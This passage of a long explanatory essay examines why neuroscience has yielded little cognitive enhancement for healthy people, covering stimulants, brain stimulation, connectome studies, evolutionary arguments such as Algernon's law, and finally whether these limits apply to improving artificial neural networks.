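Defenders of neuroscience can reply that much of this is not enhancement either. Extra iodine does nothing for someone who already has enough, and a child's blood lead cannot fall below zero. If a stimulant that restores a tired person's performance does not count as an enhancer, neither should a treatment that prevents a deficiency. On this view, it is unfair to compare a 12-point gain from iodine in a deficient village with a 3-point gain from methylphenidate in healthy, well-fed students.

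The reply is strong for iodine and lead, but the line between preventing a defect and enhancing a healthy mind is not always clear. Bostrom points out that better conditions in the womb may do both. He also describes an experiment in which long-term treatment with a cognition-enhancing drug and a stimulating upbringing each improved rats' memories, but the two together worked no better than either alone. A single rat study is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that some enhancers mainly make up for poor surroundings.

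The reply works less well for schooling. A healthy 14-year-old who leaves school has no impairment to repair, yet the law-change studies suggest that another year of school would raise their scores for decades. If the missing year counted as a deficit, almost any improvement would count as repair.

Iodine, lead and schooling have their main effects before birth or in childhood, while most trials of drugs, electrical stimulation and brain training have enrolled adults. An adult who grew up with enough iodine and little lead, finished school and sleeps well has already received most of these benefits.

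## What the cases share: missing theory, coarse tools and slow experiments

The table below compares the main methods tried for raising healthy people's mental performance, and includes an extra year of school as a benchmark. Effects are in standard deviations. The table leaves out iodine and lead, where the gain comes from preventing harm, and embryo selection, which changes who is born.

| Method | Origin of the idea | What it changes | Effect in healthy people | Transfer | Main cost |
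|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | mostly accident | dopamine and noradrenaline throughout the brain | modafinil 0.12, methylphenidate 0.21, d-amphetamine none found | no clear gain in reasoning | lost sleep, risk of dependence |
| Drugs based on long-term potentiation (LTP) | theory of memory | chemistry of synapses throughout the brain | no large trial; the largest trials in patients failed | unknown | unclear in people; some altered mice felt more pain or unlearned fears slowly |
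| Weak scalp currents | experiments on currents and neurons | how readily neurons fire across a region | 0.19 on working memory, when added to training | 0.13 on untrained memory tasks, not significant | mild tingling |
| Implanted electrodes | brain recordings and some accidents | firing near the electrode | not measured; patients with good memories gained least | not tested | brain surgery |
| Brain training | link between working memory and reasoning | synapses active during practice | about 0.3 on working memory | about zero for reasoning in the best-controlled trials | hours of practice |
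| An extra year of school | no knowledge of the brain | knowledge and habits of thought | 0.14, or 2 IQ points | yes, on reasoning tests | a year of study |

Researchers found the drugs with the best-measured benefits mostly by luck, while the drugs designed from a theory of memory have yet to show a reliable benefit in a large trial. There are three common explanations for why neuroscience has produced so little enhancement. Neuroscientists may know the brain's parts without knowing what those parts compute. Their tools may be too coarse to change the right connections, even if they knew which ones to change. Experiments on people may also be so slow that researchers have tried only a tiny share of the possible treatments. All three explanations could be partly right, but they have different remedies.

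### Neuroscience applied to a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether standard neuroscience methods can reveal how a system computes. They applied the methods to the MOS 6502, a simple processor that engineers already understand completely. It ran the Apple I computer and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console.

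Another team had used microscope photographs of the chip to work out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. A simulation based on that map is accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor at once and remove any one of them, which nobody can do with the neurons of a human brain. They treated three games as the chip's behaviours, namely Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

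Engineers explain the chip in levels. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers held in two small stores called registers. A circuit called an adder does the sum. The adder is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether any of the methods would produce this kind of explanation.

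They began by removing one transistor at a time, much as neurologists study patients with damage to one part of the brain. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two games, but none of them was specialized for Donkey Kong or any other game. If one game has to add two numbers as it starts up and another does not, breaking the adder stops only the first game, even though any other program that adds would need the same transistors.

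The other methods also produced results that looked meaningful but said little about how the chip works:

| Method | What Jonas and Kording found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | several apparent types | the chip has only one type of transistor |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | a few respond strongly to brightness | the five they examined do not directly set brightness |
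| Averaging activity within regions | rhythms like those in brain recordings | the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | some real links, such as from the registers to the accumulator, which holds results | one real link was missing in Pitfall, and one apparent link in Donkey Kong joined two independent circuits |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | these signals exist but do not explain how the chip carries out an instruction |

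Jonas and Kording concluded that these methods would not be enough to understand the brain, even with unlimited data. They did not dismiss wiring maps, since their simulation of a chip depended on one. But although the simulation could run Donkey Kong, this did not explain how the chip ran the game.

### Is a chip a fair stand-in for a brain?

Many neuroscientists doubt that it is. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. A brain can respond differently in different situations, whereas the simulated chip always does the same thing with the same input. Jonas and Kording themselves list other differences. Neurons are slower than transistors, but far more of them work in parallel. A typical neuron also has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor,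 and the brain evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip.

They reply that most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it is small, has only one kind of part and contains no randomness. They see little reason to expect methods that fail on the chip to work better on a brain. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory partly agreed, telling Science News that it is unclear whether current methods would ever explain how the brain computes.

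The reply is weaker for some methods than for others. On the chip, 44% of the transistors were each necessary for every game, but a person can lose many neurons without noticing. Because damage affects the two systems so differently, the misleading results on the chip may not apply to brains. Neuroscientists also try to design tasks that isolate one mental process, whereas Jonas and Kording only watched the chip start up games. They acknowledge that removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. The study is good evidence that these methods can produce convincing but mistaken explanations, but weaker evidence that careful experiments with the same methods must fail.

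The microprocessor comparison can also support the case for more mapping. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) argue in *Connectomes* that nobody could reverse-engineer a microprocessor without its wiring diagram, and that neuroscience has long had to manage without one. They consider such maps necessary but not sufficient.

Christof Koch, who was chief science officer of Paul Allen's brain institute, tried to estimate how quickly the problem grows with the number of parts. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* explains that he used Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide a set of parts into groups. Three parts can be divided in 5 ways, and ten parts in 115,975. Koch put the visual cortex at 2 million parts and calculated that working through their possible interactions would take about 10 million years, even if technology kept improving at the pace of computer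 chips.

There are far fewer groupings to check if the parts form modules. Ten parts in two separate modules of five allow 52 groupings within each module and 2 between the modules, or 106 in total. Koch's calculation rules out a brute-force search, but it is a poor guide to how long understanding the brain would take, because most parts of a brain do not interact directly and nobody would need to check every grouping.

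Improving a system also doesn't always require understanding it. Hobbyists make processors run faster by raising the clock rate, without knowing how the circuits add numbers. Missing theory can therefore explain the poor record of cognitive enhancement only if the brain has no similarly simple settings left to improve, perhaps because evolution has already adjusted them.

### What the roundworm's wiring predicts

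The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons in coloured pen on printed microscope images (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). The diagram shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which pass electrical signals directly between cells. Biologists have had this diagram for decades, but it has not been enough to explain the worm's behaviour.

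Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the wiring predicts one neuron's effect on another. In 113 worms, they activated single neurons with light and recorded how the others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head, and compared the responses with the predictions of a simulation based on the wiring.

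Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other, but many such pairs showed no effect, and some pairs responded strongly where the simulation predicted almost no response. Overall, the simulation's predictions were less accurate than assuming the average response for every pair (R² was below 0). The predictions were still poor after the researchers adjusted the strength and sign of each connection to fit the measurements.

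Part of the reason is that neurons also signal outside synapses, by releasing molecules called neuropeptides that drift to other cells. A wiring diagram does not show this signalling. When Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms with defective neuropeptide release, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better, though still poorly. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of this "wireless" signalling, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that no simulation of the worm had yet included it. Randi and colleagues' experiment was limited because the worms could not move and the genetic changes it required made them less active than normal.

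Researchers can now predict parts of the worm's activity and behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues describe artificial neural networks, trained on recordings from 284 worms, that predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. Each doubling of the data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.57. If that trend continued, extending the predictions to about two minutes would take nearly five doublings, or recordings from some 8,400 worms. Another model, which simulates 136 neurons and a body with 96 muscles, reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl.

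Cohen and Dunkel (2026), in *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics*, built a model that uses the activity of 12 neurons to predict a worm's forward and backward movement and its turns to either side. They wrote that no existing model went from neural activity to movement from end to end. They also calculated which patterns of activity should steer a worm along a chosen path, as a guide for future experiments. Their model needs recordings of the neurons, so it does not predict behaviour from the wiring alone. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, published in September 2026, still describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

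The fruit fly provides some evidence that wiring can explain more than this. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord into a simulated network of 172,433 neurons. They took its settings from an earlier model and did not train it. Two fixed rules linked the network to a simulated body, so that smells and approaching objects activated its sensory neurons and the activity of its leg neurons moved the body's legs. The simulated fly reached 95% of the 32 odour sources behind walls. When the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which, keeping each neuron's number of connections the same, it reached only 18%.

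The wiring contained much of what the fly needed to find a smell. But when the researchers tested 15 pathways with known functions, only seven passed the criteria they had set in advance. They traced some of the other results to things the map leaves out, such as electrical synapses and background activity. They also had to reduce one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength to make the network's responses to smells as selective as a real fly's.

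Lifelike movement can also be misleading. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked very much like a fly, even though worms have no legs. The fly simulation is harder to dismiss, because its researchers did not train any part of it and shuffling the wiring ruined its performance. But it does not explain how the network finds the smell, so it does not show which changes would improve that ability.

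The missing-theory explanation best fits the drugs based on LTP. Researchers knew how to make synapses strengthen more easily but not which synapses store a particular skill, so it is unsurprising that some altered mice had stronger LTP but no better memory. The explanation fits schooling worst, because schooling works without a theory of the brain.

### Tools that reach too many cells

Even if neuroscientists had a complete theory and could list every synapse that would have to change for a particular person to reason better, they would have no way to make those changes.

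A swallowed drug reaches every receptor of the type it acts on. Husain and Mehta (2011), in *Cognitive enhancement by drugs in health and disease*, warn against assuming that each transmitter controls one mental function. Dopamine affects working memory, but so do serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine. Dopamine also affects emotion, and it can have opposite effects at two types of receptor. A drug that raises dopamine everywhere therefore changes many functions at once, some perhaps for the worse.

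Drugs are also imprecise in time. Neurons that release noradrenaline fire at a steady background rate, with brief bursts when something important happens. Husain and Mehta explain that the best responses seem to come with these bursts, which occur only when the background rate is moderate. A pill that raises noradrenaline for hours could interfere with signals that last a fraction of a second.

Electrical currents are more local but still affect enormous numbers of cells. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a sample of human cortex, about a cubic millimetre, with roughly 16,000 identified cells. A sponge electrode of 25 square centimetres, over cortex about 2.5 millimetres thick, covers about 6,250 cubic millimetres, which would contain about 100 million cells at that density. An implanted electrode affects far fewer, but even a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and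 523 million synapses.

A simple calculation shows why such tools might achieve little even with a perfect theory. Suppose a skill depends on N synapses, each of which needs its own change, up or down, and there are k drugs or currents, each of which changes all N synapses in a fixed pattern. If those patterns are unrelated to the changes the skill requires, the best combination of doses can on average produce only a fraction k/N of the desired change (measured by the sum of squares). With 20 drugs and a million synapses, that is 0.002%. Broad tools would work well, however, if the required change happened to match what a drug does, for example if every dopamine synapse in a region were a little too weak.

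A tool that reaches too many cells can still be useful when many of them need the same change in activity, which may be why coarse tools sometimes succeed in treating illness. Deep brain stimulation relieves the tremor of Parkinson's disease without selecting individual synapses. Reboxetine, a drug that raises noradrenaline throughout the brain, improved healthy volunteers' control of visually guided movements and strengthened the links between particular brain regions, according to Husain and Mehta.

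Researchers also cannot yet map the synapses they would need to change without slicing up a dead brain. In the human sample, people had fully checked the automated reconstruction of only 104 neurons. In rats, researchers have used light to weaken a memory and then restore it by changing the synapses of a chosen pathway. But they first had to alter the cells genetically, and they changed the pathway's synapses together rather than one by one.

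The coarseness of the tools best explains the limits of stimulants, because a user cannot choose one of their effects without the others. It is the weakest explanation for brain training. Practice mostly changes the synapses a task uses, which makes it the most selective tool available, and it reliably improves the practised skill but not reasoning. If that is because practice changes the wrong synapses, the obstacle is ignorance of which exercise to choose, which is a gap in theory.

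### Experiments that take years

A field can make progress without much theory if it can try many things quickly and keep what works. A rough formula for this kind of progress is

gain per year = treatments tested per year × share that work × gain from each

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 treatment in 50 adds 3 IQ points and researchers can run four adequate trials a year. They would find a useful treatment about once every 12 years. With 400 trials a year, they would find eight a year. Reliably detecting a 3-point gain takes roughly 780 people per trial, so 400 trials would need more than 300,000 volunteers a year.

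Ethics rules out many of the most informative experiments. Researchers cannot put electrodes into healthy brains to find out which pulses work, or give children an untested drug for ten years to see whether it raises their grades. They have to rely on patients who already need surgery, or on natural experiments such as Norway's school reform, which they cannot repeat.

Husain and Mehta point out that many studies of healthy people use a single dose because researchers want to learn how the drug acts, not how best to enhance thinking. They found very few studies of repeated doses or long-term use. Researchers also had no agreed set of tests for healthy people, which made it hard to compare drugs across studies.

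Drug approval adds to the problem because regulators approve drugs for particular medical conditions. A company with a possible memory drug therefore has a strong reason to test it first in people with dementia, schizophrenia or fragile X syndrome. If the drug fails there, the company may abandon it without learning whether it helps anyone else. If it succeeds, the trials still provide little evidence about healthy users, who have less to gain and so less reason to accept side effects. Health insurers and medical research agencies also concentrate on disease, which leaves little money for large trials in healthy people.

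The tests reflect this focus. Trials in Alzheimer's disease typically use a 70-point scale called the ADAS-Cog, which Husain and Mehta describe as fairly crude. It covers basic abilities such as naming things and knowing where one is. A healthy adult would score so well that a small improvement might not show.

However, money and a clear route to approval do not guarantee large effects. Dementia drugs have had both, yet in one large trial rivastigmine, now a standard treatment for dementia in Parkinson's disease, improved the average score by only about 2 of those 70 points. This suggests that weak funding of enhancers for healthy people is not the whole problem, although the disease destroys neurons, so a well-funded search for enhancers could have different results.

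Some outcomes also take years to appear. The researchers who linked speed training to a lower risk of dementia recruited their volunteers in the late 1990s and reported the 20-year results in 2026. A researcher who waited that long for each result before improving the method could make only two or three attempts in a career.

Slow experiments best explain the limited progress with implanted electrodes, because researchers must wait for suitable patients and usually have only about a week with each. They are the weakest explanation for scalp stimulation, which is quick and cheap to test, but where results have not converged on settings that clearly work better. Small samples are partly responsible, but that is a problem with the quality of the experiments, and running similar ones faster would not fix it.

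### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Roundworms would be good animals for comparing the three explanations. They live for about two weeks, cost little to keep and can learn to associate a smell with food. Researchers can also activate their neurons one at a time. A laboratory could try to make healthy worms learn faster in three ways. It could test thousands of drugs and doses that affect the whole animal, change individual neurons and connections by trial and error, and make the changes that a model of the worm's nervous system predicted would help. A drug or change would count as a success only if it improved learning on tasks the laboratory had not used to select it, without making the worm worse at unlearning.

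| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Some of the many drugs produce large gains | slow experiments |
| Drugs fail, but precise changes found by trial and error work | coarse tools |
| Only the changes predicted by the model work | missing theory |
| Nothing works | none of the three; the worm may have little room for improvement |

A result in worms might not apply to people, who have far more neurons and can do far more. The most practical test in people would be a trial that gave thousands of healthy volunteers different doses and combinations of existing drugs, then gave them all the same reasoning tests. A large, repeatable gain would mean that useful treatments had been available all along and researchers had not tried enough options to find them. A failure would be harder to interpret, because either coarse tools or missing theory could explain it.

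Quick experiments have improved memory in mice despite broad tools and an incomplete theory. Mice learn a maze in days, so researchers could test one genetic change after another, and 47 of the changes improved memory, although many affected the whole forebrain or body. But the tests measured memory rather than reasoning, so it remains unclear whether faster experiments on people would find a way to improve reasoning.

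## Whether evolution left easy improvements to find

Missing theory, coarse tools and slow experiments could each prevent researchers from finding improvements, but there may also be few easy ones to find. Natural selection has acted on nervous systems for more than 500 million years, so if a simple change made brains better without drawbacks, people would probably have it already.

### The argument in four steps

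1. Greater mental ability would have helped our ancestors to survive and raise children.
2. Mutations regularly produce simple changes in the brain, including changes like those that drugs make.
3. A mutation that helps its carriers spreads through the population.
4. Any simple change that would still improve the brain must therefore have a cost, or help too little to have spread.

*Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) suggests that a baby born to early modern humans could earn a college degree if raised today, and asks why the biology behind IQ has improved so little in 100,000 years if IQ is so useful. Further gains may have had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits, as the argument implies. But its least certain step is the assumption that greater intelligence helped hunter-gatherers raise more children. If it helped little, selection would not have favoured the changes,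 and easy improvements could remain.

The second step is strong for mutations that stop a gene from working. Many of the genetic changes that improved memory in mice worked similarly. In people, a new mutation disables any given gene in very roughly one of every million copies that parents pass on. A population of 10,000 people, a common estimate for much of prehistory, would have produced such a mutation about 200 times in 10,000 generations (10,000 × 2 × 10,000 / 1,000,000).

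The third step depends on the size of the benefit. Suppose, as an invented example, that 15 extra IQ points gave people 10% more surviving children, and that smaller gains helped in proportion. If s is this advantage, the ratio of gene copies with the mutation to copies without it grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. The time a mutation takes to go from one copy in 10,000 to half of all copies is then

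generations = ln(9,999) / ln(1 + s)

A new mutation also begins as a single copy, which usually disappears by chance even if it is helpful.

| IQ points from one mutation | Advantage | Chance that a new copy survives | Generations to reach half | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10% | 18% | 97 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 2% | 4% | 465 | 12,000 |
| 0.15 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,200 | 230,000 |

Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, also give 9,200 generations for an advantage of 0.1%. (They call the mutation recessive, but one that helped only people with two copies would take far longer.)

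If a mutation that added 15 points arose 200 times, it would have taken hold dozens of times, while one that added 0.15 points would probably never have done so. Even a gain of 3 points, about the size of methylphenidate's effect, would have had time to spread. Evolution has therefore probably found the large, simple improvements already, but it could easily have missed tiny ones.

### Algernon's law

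The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) stated the idea in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He named the law after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. An operation makes the mouse brilliant, and surgeons then perform it on a man with an intellectual disability, but both lose their gains and the mouse dies.

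The law covers only changes that are both simple and major. The disadvantage it predicts is reproductive, so a person might gladly accept it. Yudkowsky compares the law to Murphy's law in engineering, a rule of thumb that people can get around if they plan for it.

His later post, *Nootropics and Algernon's Law* (1997), describes three ways an enhancement could reduce reproduction. It might make people unpopular or uninterested in having children. It might run into a physical limit, such as how much energy a brain can use. Or, in the case he considers most important, it might take resources from another ability.

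He illustrates this with two abilities that each search through possibilities using about a million neurons. One considers four options at every step and can look ten steps ahead, because 4¹⁰ is about a million. If it took over all of the other ability's neurons, it would have two million, enough to look only half a step further. The person would lose one ability completely to improve the other by 5%. Brains do not literally work like this, but diminishing returns of some kind are likely.

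The essayist Gwern developed the idea in *The Algernon Argument* (2010) as a way to judge nootropics, the drugs and supplements people take to think better. A believable nootropic should have a small effect, make a complicated change or reduce reproductive fitness. Gwern has suggested that modafinil qualifies because it makes the body use more calories, which mattered when food was scarce. Gwern's evidence is that users lose weight, but they may be eating less.

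### Three answers to the challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg's *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008) turned the argument into a test called the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who proposes an enhancement should be able to explain why people have not already evolved to have it. Bostrom and Sandberg compare evolution to a great engineer and look for cases where a much worse engineer could still improve the product. They accept three kinds of answer to the challenge.

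Evolution may have left some improvements unmade because they were disadvantages in the environment where humans evolved. An adult's brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. On a diet of 2,000 calories a day, a brain 10% larger would need about 40 more calories, which is half a banana today but could have been a serious disadvantage in a famine. The benefit might not be large, however. Bostrom and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability, and larger studies have found figures closer to 0.2. Even if the correlation is entirely causal, a brain one standard deviation larger would add only 3 to 6 IQ points.

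Demands on the brain have changed too. A hunter-gatherer who concentrated on one thing for hours might have missed a predator, but office work often requires such concentration. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think that drugs such as methylphenidate, which increase focus but reduce awareness of one's surroundings, could be beneficial overall today. They are more cautious about using modafinil to sleep less, because nobody fully understands the functions of sleep.

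People may also have goals other than reproductive success. Yudkowsky gives the example of boredom, which interrupts long work that brings no obvious biological reward. A drug that reduced boredom might have left an ancestor with fewer children, but it could help a programmer finish a difficult project.

Finally, evolution may be unable to produce some designs. No animal could have evolved silicon chips to help its neurons calculate. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that this answer works only if evolution could not have produced the same effect in another way. Human cells cannot make caffeine, for example, but caffeine works by blocking receptors for adenosine, a chemical that promotes sleepiness, and a mutation could have had a similar effect by reducing the number of those receptors.

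Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse although a larger one would help. Selection can favour a gene variant for its early benefits despite later harm. The ε4 variant of the *APOE* gene, for example, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but reduces diarrhoea in childhood and may protect the developing brain. Silencing it in middle age might keep the benefits and avoid the harm.

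If none of these answers fits, Bostrom and colleagues advise great caution, though they would accept good trial evidence in place of an answer. Critics have objected that the challenge assumes organisms are optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that it is a way to look for where they are not, and that overestimating evolution would only make the challenge harder to meet.

A more serious problem is that the three answers are broad enough to explain almost any success, and researchers can attribute almost any failure to a hidden drawback. The test is most informative when they specify the drawback they expect before measuring it.

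### Trade-offs within one ability

Having more of a useful trait can worsen performance on a single task. Some psychologists explain this with ecologists' model of foraging, in which an animal must decide when to leave one patch of food for another.

In a common test, people name as many animals as they can. They usually name animals from one group, such as farm animals, until few new ones come to mind, and then switch to another group. Suppose someone names 8 animals from a group in the first 10 seconds, 4 in the next 10, then 2, then 1, and takes 20 seconds to find a new group.

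| Time on each group | Animals named | Total time, including the switch | Animals per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8 | 30 seconds | 16 |
| 20 seconds | 12 | 40 seconds | 18 |
| 30 seconds | 14 | 50 seconds | 16.8 |
| 40 seconds | 15 | 60 seconds | 15 |

The best time to switch is after 20 seconds. A drug that doubled how long people persist would help someone who usually gives up after 10 seconds and hurt someone who already switches at 20. This produces an inverted U without any assumption about dopamine, and it suggests why stimulants help weak performers most. It also implies that the ideal amount of focus depends on the task, so no dose could be best for every task.

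### Trade-offs between abilities

An enhancement may also improve one ability but weaken another. Suppose two abilities share 100 units of some resource, and each scores the square root of its share. With 50 units each, both score 7.07. Moving 30 units from one to the other raises one score to 8.94, a gain of 1.87, and lowers the other to 4.47, a loss of 2.60. If both abilities matter equally, any uneven split is worse overall than an even one.

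Colzato, Hommel and Beste (2020), in *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement*, argue that gains are likely to come with losses because neurons and brain networks compete with one another. Their main example is the balance between persistence, which keeps a person on one goal, and flexibility, which lets a person notice and switch to a better one.

They cite several experiments that found a loss alongside a gain:

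| Treatment | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | resisting distraction | updating information held in mind |
| Modafinil, in people short of sleep | performance | judgement of one's own performance |
| Weak current over one brain area | learning new number material | using that material automatically |
| The same current over another area | using the material automatically | learning it |

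Timing can also reverse an effect. Diazepam, a sedative, impairs memory of things people learn after taking it, but it can improve memory of things they learned just before.

Colzato and colleagues chose these examples to show that losses can happen, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often they do. Results from scalp stimulation also vary so much that some of these patterns could be due to chance. When an experiment finds only a gain, Colzato and colleagues suggest that the researchers may not have tested the ability that suffered. That is often true, but it makes the claim that gains come with losses hard to disprove.

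The strongest version of their view, in which every gain has an equal loss, is difficult to reconcile with the fact that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on most others. Scores on the n-back and pattern-completion tests were related in this way in the trial by Thompson and colleagues. If everyone had the same total resources and divided them differently, people who were good at one thing would tend to be bad at others. Something must therefore make some brains better at many tasks at once, even if abilities compete within each brain.

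Breeding experiments suggest that improvement is possible but has drawbacks. Biologists in Sweden bred guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. After only two generations, the two groups differed in relative brain size by about 9%, and females with larger brains did better on a numerical learning test. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. A person with plenty of food might accept a smaller gut, and perhaps even fewer children.

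### Healthy people are not at a ceiling

About one person in six has an IQ above 115, and one in 44 has an IQ above 130. Most of these people have no obvious disability that offsets their ability, and children who score highly tend to live longer. A healthy brain can therefore work considerably better than average without a new design.

Twin studies in rich countries attribute at least half of the variation in adult IQ to genetic differences, but no common variant accounts for even 1% of it. A simple model shows how there can be so much room for improvement and no single large improvement to make. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect IQ, that the helpful version of each makes up half of all copies, and that each helpful copy adds a points. Each variant then contributes a²/2 to the variance of IQ. If together they account for half of the total variance of 15², or 225,

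10,000 × a²/2 = 112.5, so a = 0.15

Everyone has two copies of each gene, so the average person would have 10,000 of a possible 20,000 helpful copies. Someone with 100 more would be expected to score 15 points higher. The model cannot be right at the extremes. It implies that a person with all 20,000 would score 1,500 points above average, and the effects must stop adding up long before that. But a person with 100 more helpful copies than average would still be within the range of people who already exist.

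In the earlier example, a mutation worth 0.15 points took 230,000 years to spread to half of all copies of the gene, even after it had become established. Selection could easily have left thousands of such differences in place. Human variation therefore shows that evolution has not made the average brain as good as it can be, but it does not refute Algernon's law, which concerns changes that are both simple and large.

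### Faults spread across the genome

Defenders of the argument can explain much of this variation as mutation load, the slightly harmful mutations that build up in a population. Each child is born with roughly 70 new mutations. Most have no effect, but a few are slightly harmful, and selection removes those slowly. If a mutation reduces its carriers' number of surviving children by 0.1%, about 1,000 people (1/0.001) carry it, on average, before it dies out. New harmful mutations arise in every generation, so everyone carries some.

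On this account, people with high ability have fewer faults than average rather than a better design. The average brain could still improve, but a drug could not repair thousands of small faults that differ from person to person.

Mutation load explains rare variants better than common ones, because selection usually keeps harmful variants rare. Common variants may persist because their effects are too small for selection to act on, or because they help in some ways and harm in others. The genetic link between higher IQ and anorexia may be an example of such a tradeoff. If so, some variants that raise IQ also harm at least some high scorers, though the average harm is small.

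### Many changes at once

The argument is weakest against many small genetic changes combined. Embryo selection already uses this approach, and editing 100 variants in one embryo could in theory do more. Each edit would copy a version that many healthy people already carry, so there is less reason to fear a large hidden harm than with a new mutation. But researchers would have to know which variants cause the difference and which only sit near those that do, and editing so many places safely is far beyond present methods.

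Yudkowsky proposed a different kind of package, in which every change would be harmful alone but the set would be beneficial. Natural selection is unlikely to assemble such a package because it acts on each change as it occurs. People have some 20,000 genes, which makes about 200 million possible pairs, so most combinations of changes have probably never occurred together in one person. Many useful designs could exist among them, but nobody could test that many pairs experimentally, so finding one would require the theory of the brain that neuroscientists lack.

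Small changes to an individual brain are another possibility. A comment in the online discussion *Evolution’s attempted blackmail of me* makes the point that a small random change should help about half of people, unless their brains are already exactly at a local optimum. This is right for very small changes, but the odds fall quickly as the change gets larger. In a model that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930, the chance that a random change helps is about

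1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where r is the size of the change, n is the number of traits it could affect, z is the distance from the best combination of those traits, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. With 100 traits and a distance of 1, a change of 0.01 helps 48% of the time, a change of 0.1 helps 31% of the time, and a change of 0.5 helps less than 1% of the time. The changes most likely to help are therefore those whose benefits are hardest to measure.

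### Where the argument still applies

The argument still gives a good reason to doubt that any single drug or electrical current could greatly raise general ability without a drawback. A drug usually acts on one or a few kinds of molecule, much as a single mutation does. If changing one of them added 15 IQ points, some people would probably have inherited a similar change, and geneticists would have found a variant with a large effect.

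The evolutionary argument applies less to memory drugs for people who would welcome a particular trade-off, and hardly at all to writing or schooling, which change what a brain works with rather than its inherited design. It also doesn't explain why results for healthy people are as small as they are. Modafinil's effect of about 2 IQ points fits the argument, but so would an effect of 5 points with a clear drawback.

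Missing theory, coarse tools and slow experiments would also produce small gains, so small gains are not enough to identify the right explanation. Trade-offs are more informative. If evolution has already made the easy improvements, a drug that clearly strengthens memory in healthy people should make something else worse, such as unlearning or flexibility, or increase energy use. A large trial that tested for these drawbacks and found none would count against the argument, unless one of Bostrom and Sandberg's three answers clearly applied to that drug.

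## How a neural network differs from a brain as something to improve

An artificial neural network is a program made up mostly of numbers called weights, which set how strongly its simple units affect one another. Engineers do not choose the weights by hand. A training procedure adjusts them until the network performs well, rather as experience adjusts synapses. Brains and trained networks are both large, learned systems that are hard to explain, so a sceptic may expect the study of networks to pay off as poorly as neuroscience has. The argument runs as follows:

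1. Neuroscientists have detailed but partial knowledge of the brain.
2. That knowledge has produced little enhancement in healthy people.
3. The main cause is the gap between knowing a system's parts and knowing what to change.
4. AI researchers face the same gap with trained networks.
5. Partial understanding of a network's internals will therefore yield few ways to improve it.

There is strong evidence that neuroscientists know a lot about the brain and that healthy people have gained little from that knowledge. The argument is weaker on why the gains were small and on whether the same cause applies to neural networks. Even if the conclusion is right, it rules out an intelligence explosion only if AI systems improve mainly through an understanding of their internals.

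### The complexity brake

The idea that ability has to wait for understanding has a well-known source in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in October 2011 by Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Greaves. They disputed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machine intelligence would far exceed human intelligence by 2045, an event known as the singularity. They argued that faster computers would not be enough, because nobody could write the necessary software without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition".

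*The Singularity Isn't Near* predicted that understanding of the brain would come slowly because of the complexity brake, which means that scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system. Breakthroughs also arrive irregularly, and AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the discovery of long-term potentiation among the essay's examples.

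According to AI Impacts, Allen and Greaves considered two other routes to the software. One was to copy a brain without fully understanding it. They doubted that a scan would be enough, and Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* relays their comparison that nobody could simulate a bird's flight from a complete anatomical diagram alone. The other was to build an intelligent machine from scratch. They thought this was unlikely to be quick either, partly because they expected the complexity brake to slow AI research too.

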